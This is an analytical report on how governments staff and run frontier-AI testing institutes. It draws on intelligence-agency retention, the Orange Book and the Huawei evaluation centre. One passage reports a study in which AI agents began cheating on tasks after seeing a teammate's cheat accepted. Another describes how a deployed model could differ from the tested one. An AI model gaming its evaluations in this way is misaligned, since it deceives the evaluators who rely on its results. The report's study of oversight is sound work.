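Hiring people for limited terms suits a field where knowledge goes out of date quickly, because each new recruit brings recent experience. However, the institute also keeps losing people who have learned how its tests work. The British advertisement for a cyber researcher asked for at least 24 months, which seems a sensible minimum. A recruit who spent half of a one-year term waiting for a security clearance would have little time left for useful work.

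**Reserves and surge schemes.** The Institute for Law & AI proposes a national reserve of experts whom the government would vet in advance, train together and call up in a crisis. They would have employment protections like those of military reservists. The institute also suggests paying contractors a retainer so they can start at once. Mahmood proposes a reserve attached to Tech Force and a $100 million pilot at the Pentagon. Its members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs.

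In principle, 130 days is enough for one reservist to work on two campaigns a year of the same length as the 76-day campaign, which contains about 54 weekdays. But a reservist employed by a developer would have a conflict of interest in testing its models or a competitor's. The most suitable reservists would come from universities, non-profits and national laboratories, but fewer people there have current experience with frontier training than at developers.

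The Institute for Law & AI argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would cost too much. That may be true of a staff large enough for any AI emergency, but routine elicitation needs dozens of people year-round. A reserve could add specialists when several important models arrive together, provided a permanent team has the tasks and scaffolds ready for them.

### Turnover at the institutes

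In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as the US centre's new director within days. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into his tenure, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post account that the White House acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic. But a Commerce Department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still completing the joining process.

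His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director in the coming weeks. By 8 November, the centre still had no permanent head and the director of NIST was filling the post, according to ABC News. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

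The British institute has lost senior people too. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of its founders, left the civil service in August 2024 (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). In September 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced Oliver Ilott as head on an interim basis (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). By the end of November 2026 the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Its careers page now describes Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director, and its list of vacancies invites interest in the research director's post. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

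Leadership changes don't show how many engineers leave, and engineer turnover matters more for elicitation. ABC News mentions departures from the US centre without giving a number. Some turnover is normal in a field where people change jobs often, and it can bring in new knowledge. The Burns case is more damaging because recent work at a leading developer is among the best qualifications for the job. If someone can also lose the job over it, other candidates from the same companies have good reason not to apply.

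### AI agents as evaluators' labour

A government could avoid many of these hiring problems if AI agents could do the scarce specialists' work. Recent results make it plausible that agents could do part of it. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a group of 24 experts. Models' efficiency on this measure had been doubling about every three months. Improving a scaffold is similar work, since it consists of many small experiments with a score after each one.

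*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) tested agents on ten faults in small open models, including deception and flattery of the user. The agents' best methods reduced the faults more than ideas from 28 experienced researchers did. Again, people had already defined the problem and how to measure success.

Agents do much worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked them to choose the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November. Two scored near chance and one below it.

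Evaluators can already use agents to vary prompts and scaffolds, draft tasks and do a first reading of failed runs. They need to check the results for cheating, which may spread through a team of agents. In a November 2026 study by Sumer Vaid, 94% of agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

Evaluators who use AI agents to automate their work may need versions with reduced safeguards, because the strongest public models may refuse to help with hacking or biology. For secret tasks, the agents would also have to run on classified computers, which are scarce. Attackers can use agents too, which raises the effort that evaluators have to match, so a government that automates its work may only keep pace.

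A small team can leave most of the repetitive tuning to agents, but people still have to decide which attacker and which harm a test should represent, and whether a low score reflects the model's limits or poor elicitation. They also have to confirm that apparent successes are real, which in biology may mean laboratory work. Someone has to negotiate access with the developer and defend the result to ministers or the White House. The team needs at least one person in each important field who could do the work without agents.

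## Staff retention in signals-intelligence agencies

The AI institutes need to keep the specialists they hire, but they are only a few years old, and most of what is publicly known about their turnover concerns leaders. Signals-intelligence agencies, which intercept communications and break into foreign computers, have a much longer record. They employ mathematicians, engineers and hackers whom private companies would pay more, and some stay for decades. Two senior officials who had worked at the NSA for 31 and 33 years were interviewed for *NSA is losing talent over low pay, flagging morale and reorganization* (2018), a Washington Post story in The Virginia Gazette.

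The comparison has limits, most of which make an AI institute's task harder. Private companies usually can't legally break into foreign networks to collect intelligence, so people who want to do that work legally have to do it for a state. Eliciting a model's capabilities is legal, and people can also do that work at AI developers. The pay gap is also wider in AI. The Gazette story put total pay in private cybersecurity at up to $200,000 or more, compared with the median of over $500,000 at the leading AI companies.

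Size also helps agencies keep staff. An agency with tens of thousands of employees can offer a bored specialist a different job in the same building, which an AI institute with 100 or 200 technical staff often can't. Finally, the agencies train many of their specialists themselves, whereas an AI institute depends on knowledge that people mostly acquire at the developers.

### The NSA since 2009

The NSA's attrition rate, the share of staff who leave in a year, had risen steadily since 2009 and was just under 6% in early 2017, according to The Star's *US spy agency risks talent exodus amid morale slump, Trump fears* (2017), a Reuters story. The agency had roughly 36,000 employees, so if the rate applied to all of them, about 2,100 left each year.

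According to figures from January 2018, attrition at the NSA was 5.6% among specialists in science, technology and mathematics, and 8% or 9% among hackers and staff at the agency's round-the-clock cyberattack monitoring centre. These rates were low for the technology industry, and the NSA was filling its vacancies. But a senior intelligence official told the Post that most of the new people lacked the experience of those who had left. A former official said some groups had lost almost half their staff, and that the agency had cut or slowed projects as a result. An entire elicitation team is about the size of one such group, so it could suffer similar losses even when attrition across the agency is low.

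In 2023 the NSA began its largest hiring surge in three decades, aiming to recruit more than 3,000 people by the end of the year. Clark reports in *NSA Focuses on Talent as Pace of Technology Quickens* that the agency's director, General Paul Nakasone, linked recruitment and retention to generational change. Ten years earlier, 70% of the workforce had been baby boomers. By 2023 more than half were millennials or younger. Nakasone wanted to make it easier for them to move between government and industry.

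The National Security Agency (NSA) shed around 2,000 people in 2025 through dismissals, voluntary departures and deferred resignations, in which staff agreed to leave early and stayed on the payroll for a set period. Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* also reports that the administration fired the director, General Timothy Haugh, in April, and that the agency's top lawyer lost her job. An acting director was still in charge seven months after Haugh's firing.

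Two thousand people is close to the number the NSA would have lost in an ordinary year at the 2017 rate, but this time the government did not intend to replace them. A general offer to leave may also appeal most to people who can easily find other work, though no public figures show who took it. The effects of cutting recruitment can outlast the cuts. The NSA stopped hiring for a programme that brings in young lawyers, and a former official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *A leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten NSA morale, operational strength* expected that rebuilding it could take up to five years.

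By September 2026 the NSA was planning another overhaul, with five mission centres, including new ones for AI, China and cyber operations. Work was due to start in October, according to *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Trump's Spy Agency 'Begging' Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* (Francis, 2026) describes the NSA trying to get former employees back. If that is right, the agency was trying to regain experience it had lost a year earlier, when the government paid staff to leave.

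### GCHQ

GCHQ has complained about pay for at least 15 years. In 2011 its director, Iain Lobban, told Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee that he was losing internet specialists every month to companies such as Microsoft and Google. "I can't compete with their salaries," he said, according to BBC News' *GCHQ in Cheltenham struggles to keep 'internet whizzes'*. The committee later warned that the growth of the country's cyber work depended on solving this problem, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Poaches Cyber Talent From Britain’s Spy Agency*. The Record's *GCHQ shrinks amid recruitment and retention challenges* reports that GCHQ's headcount was at a three-year low in the committee's second most recent annual figures.

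The agency has grown since then. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) gives staff totals and hires but no attrition rate. A rough rate can be calculated from the number who left, which equals the staff at the start of the year plus hires, minus the staff at the end.

| Year to 31 March | Hires | Original target | Target after cuts | Staff at end of year | Implied attrition |
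|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 386 | 739 | – | 7,082 | – |
| 2023 | 586 | 820 | 601 | 7,162 | 7% |
| 2024 | 774 | 1,131 | 911 | 7,549 | 5% |

These rates are approximate because the staff totals count full-time equivalents, the hires may be a headcount, and the intelligence agencies were moving some corporate staff into a shared team at the time. The rates are still close to the NSA's.

GCHQ's more obvious problem was recruitment. In each of the last two years, it lowered its recruitment target because it lacked the capacity to recruit and vet enough people, and it fell almost a third short of the original target. A pay rise would have done little to increase that capacity.

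### Training, bonuses and special pay

The US armed forces have tried to keep their hackers with contracts as well as money. The most closely studied job is the Interactive On-Net Operator, who carries out operations inside other people's networks. Training and certification take from one to nearly three years and cost $220,000 to $500,000 per person, according to *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office.

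The Navy and the Air Force required three years' service after this training. The Army's general rules implied about 1.9 years for officers, but staff found them hard to apply because the course was not on the official list, and some officers left soon after qualifying. The Marine Corps required no extra service, so a marine who trained as early as possible had only about 13 months left to serve. A civilian institute can't make people stay like this, but it runs the same risk of paying for skills that another employer will use. *NSA Struggles to Retain Top Cyber Talent* (Roll Call, 2015) had already reported that most people who left the NSA did so after extensive specialised training.

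GAO also found that high overall staffing can hide shortages in particular roles. In 2021, the Army had filled 98% of its posts for enlisted cyber specialists, but officials said that three of the eight roles, among the most valuable, were critically short of staff. Similarly, an AI institute could have many technical staff but no one who can run reinforcement learning on a large model.

The armed forces spent at least $160 million a year on cyber retention bonuses from 2017 to 2021 and still had trouble keeping qualified people. The bonuses may still have been worthwhile. The Army offered a trained operator $92,000 over six years, while a replacement cost about $400,000. Ignoring differences in how long people stay, such a bonus pays for itself if at least 23% of those who accept it would otherwise have left (92 ÷ 400). Whether that many would have left is unknown, because the Pentagon had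 not measured how efficiently it used these payments.

The Department of Homeland Security tried a more ambitious reform. In November 2021, after seven years of preparation, it launched the Cybersecurity Talent Management System, which exempts cyber jobs from many federal hiring and pay rules, tests candidates' skills and considers market pay when setting salaries. The department hoped to make 150 offers by the end of September 2022 but had hired only about four people by August, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent is slow* (2022). By April 2023 it had hired about 80, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023).

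*Finding 500,000* (Hysen, 2024), testimony to Congress by the department's chief information officer, gives the fullest results. By May 2024, the department had made about 345 offers and brought in 189 people from nearly 25,000 applications, but it still had nearly 2,000 cyber vacancies. Hysen admitted that the launch had taken too long and said that security vetting sometimes determined how quickly the department could hire.

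Hysen also reported a two-year retention rate of 94%, against an average of 80% in the technology industry. This is weak evidence that better pay improves retention, because only about four people could have completed two years by then. A group that small cannot produce a rate of 94%, so the department must have calculated it another way, probably by including people who had joined more recently. Hysen himself said more data was needed. By November 2025 immigration officials wanted to use the system too, but Nextgov/FCW's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program* (2025) still gave only the 2024 hiring figures.

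An older scheme in the same department shows how bonuses can go to the wrong people. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, spent more than $138 million on cyber incentives from 2020 to 2024. The Record's *DHS inspector general* reports that it kept no proper record of who received them. FEDmanager's *Money Meant to Retain Top Cyber Talent Was Misused by CISA* reports that at least 240 ineligible employees got $21,000 to $25,000 a year. The payments eventually covered nearly half the staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025). CISA told Cybersecurity Dive that it would end them and rely on the newer pay system. A bonus that goes to half an agency is unlikely to meet the 23% test, because too many recipients would have stayed anyway.

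### Why people stay and leave

No source here isolates the effect of a single cause, so the evidence is mostly testimony, timing and comparisons between groups.

Pay is the most consistently supported reason for leaving. Officials in both countries have cited it for years, and the NSA's hackers, who had some of the best outside offers, left faster than its other technical staff. Yet about 94% of NSA employees stayed each year, even though relatively junior people in industry could earn more than the agency's top officials. A pay gap draws some people away, but most will tolerate a large one. It is unknown whether they would tolerate the much larger gap in AI.

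Clearance delays are equally well documented, but as an obstacle to joining. GCHQ cut its hiring targets because of the delays, Hysen complained about them, and Marine Corps officials gave them as one reason for unfilled posts, but none of these sources blames them for departures.

The evidence that politics affects retention is stronger for 2025 than for 2017. In 2017 half a dozen cybersecurity executives told Reuters that more intelligence staff had been looking for private jobs since President Trump took office, but this was only their impression, and they had an interest in hiring those staff. In 2025 the link was direct, because the government set out to reduce the workforce. CISA shrank by 28%, from about 3,300 people in January 2025 to 2,389, according to MeriTalk. No plausible bonus scheme could have offset a cut of that size. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary told Congress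 that the department planned to rebuild CISA's workforce over about 12 months once the agency had a new director.

Former NSA employees complained about a restructuring under Admiral Michael Rogers that merged the agency's spying and network-defence sides. One called it "an enormous distraction". But attrition had been rising since 2009, about five years before Rogers took over, so the restructuring can only have added to an existing trend. The former employees also mentioned promotion by seniority, difficulty getting even simple software tools, and the restrictions and suspicion that followed leaks by contractors. One said that staff "tend to quit in packs", since one resignation prompts others.

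The evidence that mission keeps staff in these agencies comes largely from what long-serving staff say about themselves. Daniel Ennis, who retired after 33 years, told the Post that "there are things you can do there that you can't do anywhere else". His remark covers both a sense of purpose and the legal authority to do work that would be a crime outside the agency. Both probably help retention, but the hackers, who benefit most from that authority, still left at a higher rate than other technical staff. Early access to competing companies' models gives an AI institute a weaker version of the same attraction.

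Secrecy could either help or hurt retention, but there is less evidence about it than about the other factors. Staff who can't describe their achievements may find it harder to get another job, and so stay. Some who left the NSA in 2025 found that their specialised skills did not match what companies wanted, though the job market was also crowded. But Ellison Anne Williams, a former NSA researcher, started a data-security company in 2016 and hired more than ten people from the agency. Secrecy may also put off recruits who value the freedom to publish that UK AISI offers.

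### A model of attrition and experience

A simple model shows how much attrition matters. Suppose an organisation stays the same size, replaces everyone who leaves, and loses staff at a constant yearly rate *a*, whatever their length of service. Of the people hired at any one time, a share e^(−*at*) remains after *t* years. Adding up everyone hired more than *T* years ago gives the share of staff with at least *T* years' experience:

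∫ from *T* to ∞ of *a*·e^(−*at*) d*t* = e^(−*aT*)

If people need two years to become fully skilled, annual attrition of 6% leaves 89% of staff fully skilled, and attrition of 25% leaves 61%. The table also includes two rates in between and the share of staff who joined within the past year, which is 1 − e^(−*a*), where *a* is the annual attrition rate.

| Yearly attrition | Roughly equivalent to | Over two years' experience | Joined in the past year |
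|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | The NSA in 2017 | 89% | 6% |
| 8.5% | NSA hackers in 2018 | 84% | 8% |
| 11% | The industry average given by Hysen | 80% | 10% |
| 25% | An average stay of four years | 61% | 22% |

Lower attrition saves a lot of money when training is expensive. In a group of 100 specialists, cutting the rate from 25% to 6% would mean 19 fewer departures a year. At the Army's replacement cost of $400,000, that would save $7.6 million a year, enough to pay each of the 100 an extra $76,000.

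The model understates the staffing problems of small and new teams. If an institute has two reinforcement-learning engineers and 25% attrition, the chance of losing at least one in a given year is 44% (1 − 0.75²), and higher still if people tend to leave together. Growth also dilutes experience. If staff numbers rise at a yearly rate *g*, the fully skilled share of staff becomes e^(−(*a*+*g*)*T*). An institute growing at 40% a year would have only 40% of its staff fully skilled, even with the NSA's attrition rate. Fixed terms are worse, because if everyone left after exactly two years, nobody would have more than two years' experience.

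So far the model treats experience as permanent. If knowledge of the newest AI models lasts only about a year, someone who joins from a developer and doesn't keep up with new models will be out of date before becoming fully skilled in the institute's own work. At 6% attrition, 89% of the staff would know the institute's methods well, but only the 6% who had just arrived would have current knowledge from industry. Raising attrition is a poor remedy, because the rate would have to be 69% for half the staff to be recent arrivals, and only a quarter would then have two years' experience.

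The institute therefore has to give its long-serving staff time to work with new models. If that takes two months of each person's year, a team of twelve does the work of ten. This is probably better than constantly replacing people, though it gives staff the skills that developers want to hire for.

Former employees who return after working at a developer are especially valuable because they know the institute's methods and bring back recent knowledge. Nakasone wanted easier movement between government and industry, which would help such people return, as long as they don't have to wait a year for a new clearance.

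## Earlier government testing of commercial technology

Intelligence agencies have tested private companies' products before, with access that ordinary customers didn't have. Two programmes left a detailed public record. In the 1980s and 1990s the NSA rated the security of commercial computer systems. From 2010, a British centre working to GCHQ's requirements examined telephone-network equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei.

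### The Orange Book

By the late 1960s the US armed forces wanted to let many people share one computer, including people without clearance for everything stored on it. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the Defense Department first paid for research into secure systems of its own, then decided in the late 1970s to evaluate products companies were already selling instead. Officials considered putting the evaluation centre in the standards agency now called NIST, but chose the NSA, where it opened in 1981.

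The centre published its criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover, in August 1983. They defined seven levels. The counts below come from Lipner's table of completed evaluations and include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Level | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that met no higher level | – |
| C1 | Users can decide who else may read their files | 1 |
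| C2 | The same, with a record of each user's actions and no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | The system labels data by secrecy and enforces the labels | 28 |
| B2 | The same, with a more carefully structured design | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | The same, with a formal mathematical specification of the design | 4 |

An online summary, *The Orange Book*, places the largest steps between C2 and B1 and between B3 and A1. At the C levels, users could share their files as they wished, but from B1 upwards the system had to stop secret data from reaching anyone without clearance, even if a user or program tried to pass it on.

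A vendor submitted a product, and a team from the centre studied its design, checked its security functions and decided which level it met. The evaluators worked for the government or for non-profit research centres that it funds. They relied heavily on documents. NIST's list of the programme's publications includes a standard evaluation questionnaire from 1989 and guides to tracking a product's versions and delivering it to customers unaltered.

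Evaluators and vendors soon disagreed about what the criteria meant. A 1982 draft had named example products for each level, but the final text left them out. The draft had listed RACF, IBM's access-control software, as an example of C2, but in 1984 RACF received only C1, apparently because a new file could contain data left over from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought that preventing this would slow the system too much, but a competing product prevented it and received C2.

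Lipner describes a similar loss of experience among the evaluators, though he gives no turnover figures. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary, but the evaluators who applied them often lacked that background. Evaluators began asking for detailed design documents even at C2, where the written requirements were minimal. Because the evaluators had the final say, vendors had little choice but to hire staff to produce documents that their own developers didn't use.

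The programme was also slow. Lipner doesn't say how long an evaluation typically took, but the centre completed only 24 in its first eight years, up to 1991. A product could be old by the time it had a rating. Windows NT 4.0 went on sale in 1996 and received its C2 rating in December 1999, the same month Microsoft finished its successor, Windows 2000.

The NSA had expected vendors to start at C2 and move up quickly, but few customers wanted the higher levels. In one navy experiment, an email system with strict secrecy labels was almost unusable. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security product in 1990 for lack of a market. The levels were also meant for standalone computers, as Schaefer points out in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, but customers were connecting theirs to networks.

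A 1987 government policy, under the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. This created demand at the low end of the rating scale, and evaluators completed 52 evaluations between 1992 and 1998. The policy did little to create demand for systems rated B2 and above, and no vendor started a new product at those levels.

### The move to commercial laboratories

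The NSA's programme accepted only American vendors. Other countries set up their own schemes, so a company that sold in both the United States and Europe needed two evaluations. At the end of the 1990s governments replaced the American and European criteria with a shared standard, the Common Criteria. By 2015, 17 countries carried out evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

Commercial laboratories already evaluated products in parts of Europe, and the United States adopted the same model. The NSA and NIST formed a partnership in 1997 to run the American scheme. Vendors pay an accredited laboratory to evaluate their products, and government staff check its work. The number of government evaluators no longer limited how many products could be evaluated, and a vendor could use one certificate in many countries. The arrangement also created a potential conflict of interest,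 because the laboratory's customer was the company whose product it was judging.

The new evaluations still emphasized documents. In the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products turned out to be no harder to attack than others. In 2014 the officials running the US scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems added too little security to justify their cost. The scheme now runs only narrow tests of specified features.

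Lipner judges that the Orange Book did more harm than good, although he credits it with making vendors take security seriously and leading to international cooperation. He reviewed the criteria before publication and later ran Microsoft's secure-development programme, so he knew both sides, but he may favour the vendors. The 2014 decision supports his view because it came from the successor to the Orange Book programme.

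### What the Orange Book implies for AI testing

The most useful finding for AI is that rated products were no harder to attack. Evaluators had checked that a product contained the required features, which is a different task from trying to break in. Elicitation is closer to breaking in, since the tester tries to get the result an attacker would want. An AI institute could still drift towards the older approach, because running a fixed set of benchmarks and reviewing a developer's paperwork are quicker than elicitation and easier to defend in a dispute.

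Fixed criteria also become outdated. The Defense Department's advisers were drafting evaluation levels in 1979, and evaluators were still applying the resulting book almost 20 years later. UK AISI's short hacking tasks became too easy for some models within a few years. A requirement to match a named attacker should last longer than a list of tasks or features, because testers can change their methods without rewriting the rule. But it would need worked examples. The quarrel over RACF suggests that if a government sets a threshold for dangerous capability and leaves each team to interpret it, teams may interpret it differently.

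Slow evaluation would do even more damage in AI, where a developer may replace a model within months. Under the US framework, testers have at most 30 days before a model goes to the developer's other partners, which is too short for a design review like the Orange Book's.

The problem of weak demand applies less directly to AI testing. An Orange Book rating had value only if customers wanted it, whereas a capability test can inform a government's decision even if no customer hears of it. But as long as testing is voluntary, the developer still has to see some benefit in taking part.

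### The Huawei centre

Huawei became a major supplier to British telephone networks after winning a contract with BT in 2004. The government worried that the equipment might expose the networks to spying or sabotage. Under a 2010 agreement, the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* (2015) explains that Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and paid all its costs, but that the centre's primary obligation was to meet GCHQ's requirements.

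A parliamentary committee asked for stronger supervision in 2013, and the government created the Oversight Board the following year. The head of GCHQ's cybersecurity work, later the chief executive of its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), chaired the board. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government, the telephone companies and Huawei. The board worked by consensus, but if members disagreed, GCHQ could make the decision.

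The centre had a secure building where it held Huawei's source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write. Its staff tested single products and "solutions", meaning several products connected as they would be in a real network. The NCSC wanted them to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

| Year | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations | Staff | Board's conclusion |
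|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | 4 | Not given | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2015 | 10 | 4 | 30 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | 27 | 3 | Not given | Only limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | 3 | 38 | Only limited assurance |
| 2019 | 42 | 4 | 39 | Only limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24 | 5 | 39 | No overall improvement in product quality |

The pandemic caused most of the fall in 2020, because staff could only do the core work inside the building. The earlier rise came partly from hiring and partly from software the centre wrote to scan Huawei's very large code base. These counts can't be compared directly with the Orange Book's, because the centre was looking for flaws rather than certifying products. But they suggest that a permanent team with the code already on its premises can work quickly.

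### Recruiting vetted company employees

Every permanent member of staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that British intelligence officers hold. It typically took six months, and recruits worked under escort until it came through. The board's *Annual Report 2016* gives a rare count of how many candidates such a process loses. From April to December 2015:

- 359 people applied
- 115 had a telephone interview
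- 29 had an interview in person
- 12 received an offer
- 9 accepted, and one of those withdrew before starting

The centre therefore hired about one applicant in 45. Recruitment agencies had also put forward 67 people who failed to meet the basic conditions for clearance. Some recruits failed later, and the centre removed three in 2017 and one in 2018.

Six people resigned in 2019, and staff numbers fell as low as 34. Two more resigned in 2020. With a staff of about 39, yearly attrition was roughly 15% and then 5%, compared with 6% at the NSA in 2017. Rates can vary this much in a small team. The centre had its own career structure, which let specialists earn promotion for technical skill. The board said this helped keep people, but offered no comparison to support the claim.

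An AI institute could copy the escort system, which let recruits start before their clearance arrived. The centre needed people who were good at finding flaws in telephone equipment and could pass the strictest vetting, and even with Huawei's money it took years to add about ten staff. Few people can run reinforcement learning on a frontier model, so a team that required the same clearance for everyone might recruit even more slowly.

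### What the centre found

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British telephone companies in 2018. The board's *Annual Report 2019* describes basic faults, such as default passwords and memory overflows that messages from the public network could trigger. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had six copies, but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. In places, programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one.

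The NCSC believed that these defects, which any attacker could exploit, came from poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state. Britain had no similar centre for Huawei's competitors, so the findings can't show whether their equipment was better. AI institutes can avoid this limitation by running the same tests on several developers' models.

Finding a flaw didn't guarantee that anyone would act on it. According to the board's *Annual Report 2018*, one telephone company deployed a Huawei text-messaging system despite problems that the evaluation had found. The company was expected to upgrade to a version that the centre could evaluate, but had not done so a year later. Huawei promised in 2018 to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but in 2020 the board was still waiting for a convincing plan.

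### Payment and independence

The centre's published record suggests that it wasn't lenient towards Huawei, even though Huawei paid for it. The safeguards around it probably explain why. The NCSC approved the programme of evaluations and led the appointment of senior staff. The managing director who retired in 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ. Results went to the NCSC, the affected telephone companies and Huawei at the same time, so Huawei couldn't suppress them. In 2019 the centre delayed giving Huawei the full details of a nationally significant flaw so that British networks could protect themselves first.

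The accounting firm Ernst & Young also audited the centre's independence every year, at the government's expense, and found no major concerns. The audit did not cover the quality of the technical work, which the NCSC judged itself. The NCSC repeatedly called the staff "world-class", but its assessment was not fully independent because it had helped to design the arrangement and choose the people who ran it.

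The centre's reliance on Huawei for money was a smaller problem than its dependence on the company in other ways. The board's *Annual Report 2021* records that in 2020 Huawei was late in meeting six of nine requests for hardware, though this did not disrupt the work. A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. When the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, the restrictions also applied to the centre because it was legally part of Huawei's British company, and deliveries of testing tools were delayed. In November 2020 the centre moved into a separate company, still indirectly owned by Huawei, to escape the listing.

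For AI, the case supports letting developers pay for some of the testing, provided the government controls the plan, the senior appointments and the release of results. It also supports putting delivery times and the choice of models into a binding agreement. However, the government had more leverage over Huawei than it has over most AI developers. Huawei wanted to keep selling equipment to British networks, and had to cooperate with the centre to do so. A developer that submits models voluntarily can respond to a harsh report by withdrawing.

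The programme's public record ended soon after ministers decided, in July 2020, to remove Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The immediate reason for the removal was a change in US sanctions, which the NCSC feared would make some future products impossible to assess properly. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* cites a Telegraph report that the culture secretary decided in 2021 to stop publishing the board's annual reports. Those reports had given outsiders much of their evidence that the centre was independent.

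### Matching the tested version to the deployed one

The centre's hardest problem was proving that the source code it had read was the code running in British networks. Equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. The centre therefore had to compile the source code itself and show that the result was equivalent to the binary Huawei had supplied.

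For most products, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) couldn't link the source code to the binary. Some of Huawei's tools produced different output from the same source, and the computers used for compiling contained leftovers from earlier work. Huawei had also sent the centre only some of its source code. When it sent everything again in 2017, every package was larger. In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the HCSEC Oversight Board was still satisfied that any risks from Huawei's involvement had been sufficiently mitigated. The next year it cut its assurance to "limited", citing the missing link between source and binary as a main reason.

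GCHQ first demanded proper tracking of versions in 2010, but by early 2018 the centre could reproduce only one product, and no British telephone company could install that version because it wasn't compatible with their other equipment. The board's *Annual Report 2020* counts eight successful matches but calls each a "bespoke project" rather than a normal result of Huawei's process. Huawei also maintained several versions of the same product at once. Four telephone companies were using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to examine them all.

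The evidence did not support Huawei's announcement in April 2019 that the board's latest report had confirmed that its equipment contained no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). The NCSC had said only that it did not believe the known defects came from state interference. Reading the source code could not rule out a backdoor in the equipment, because nobody could show that the binaries had been built from that code.

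Part of this problem is much easier to solve for AI models, because a model's weights are data, with no compiler between what the tester receives and what the service runs. The tester can compute a cryptographic hash of the weights (a short code that changes if even one weight changes) and compare it with the hash of the deployed file. But developers convert weights, for example to lower precision, and each conversion changes the hash, so they would have to record every step.

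A matching hash proves that two files are the same, but the tester also needs evidence that the service uses that file. The developer could send some requests to another model, or alter the instructions, filters and tools around the model without changing the weights. Inspectors could check the servers, or the chips could sign a record of what they load. Either would require the developer's cooperation.

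Reduced-safeguard versions create a difficulty that Huawei's equipment didn't. Their weights may differ from the released model's on purpose, so the hashes can't match, and testers have to compare performance instead. To detect a difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of attempts needed on each version is roughly

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

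Telling a 50% rate from a 55% rate takes about 1,560 attempts on each version. Short questions therefore suit this check better than long hacking runs, though they may miss a difference that appears only on long tasks.

Small differences between versions can matter. The later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network that the first never had. A test report should therefore give the hash of each version tested, describe the software around it, and state which later changes would require a new test. Periodic checks after release would show whether the developer had made such a change.

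With an open-weight model, anyone can confirm that they have the file the government tested. This helps businesses that want to run the model unchanged, but it offers little protection against attackers, who can alter their own copies.

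## Government programmes that find, buy and keep software vulnerabilities

The Huawei centre looked for flaws so that someone could fix them. Intelligence agencies also look for flaws they can exploit, and the specialists who do this have many of the skills an elicitation team needs. Like these agencies, an AI testing body must decide whether to employ such people or buy their work, when to tell a company about a weakness, and how to store dangerous tools.

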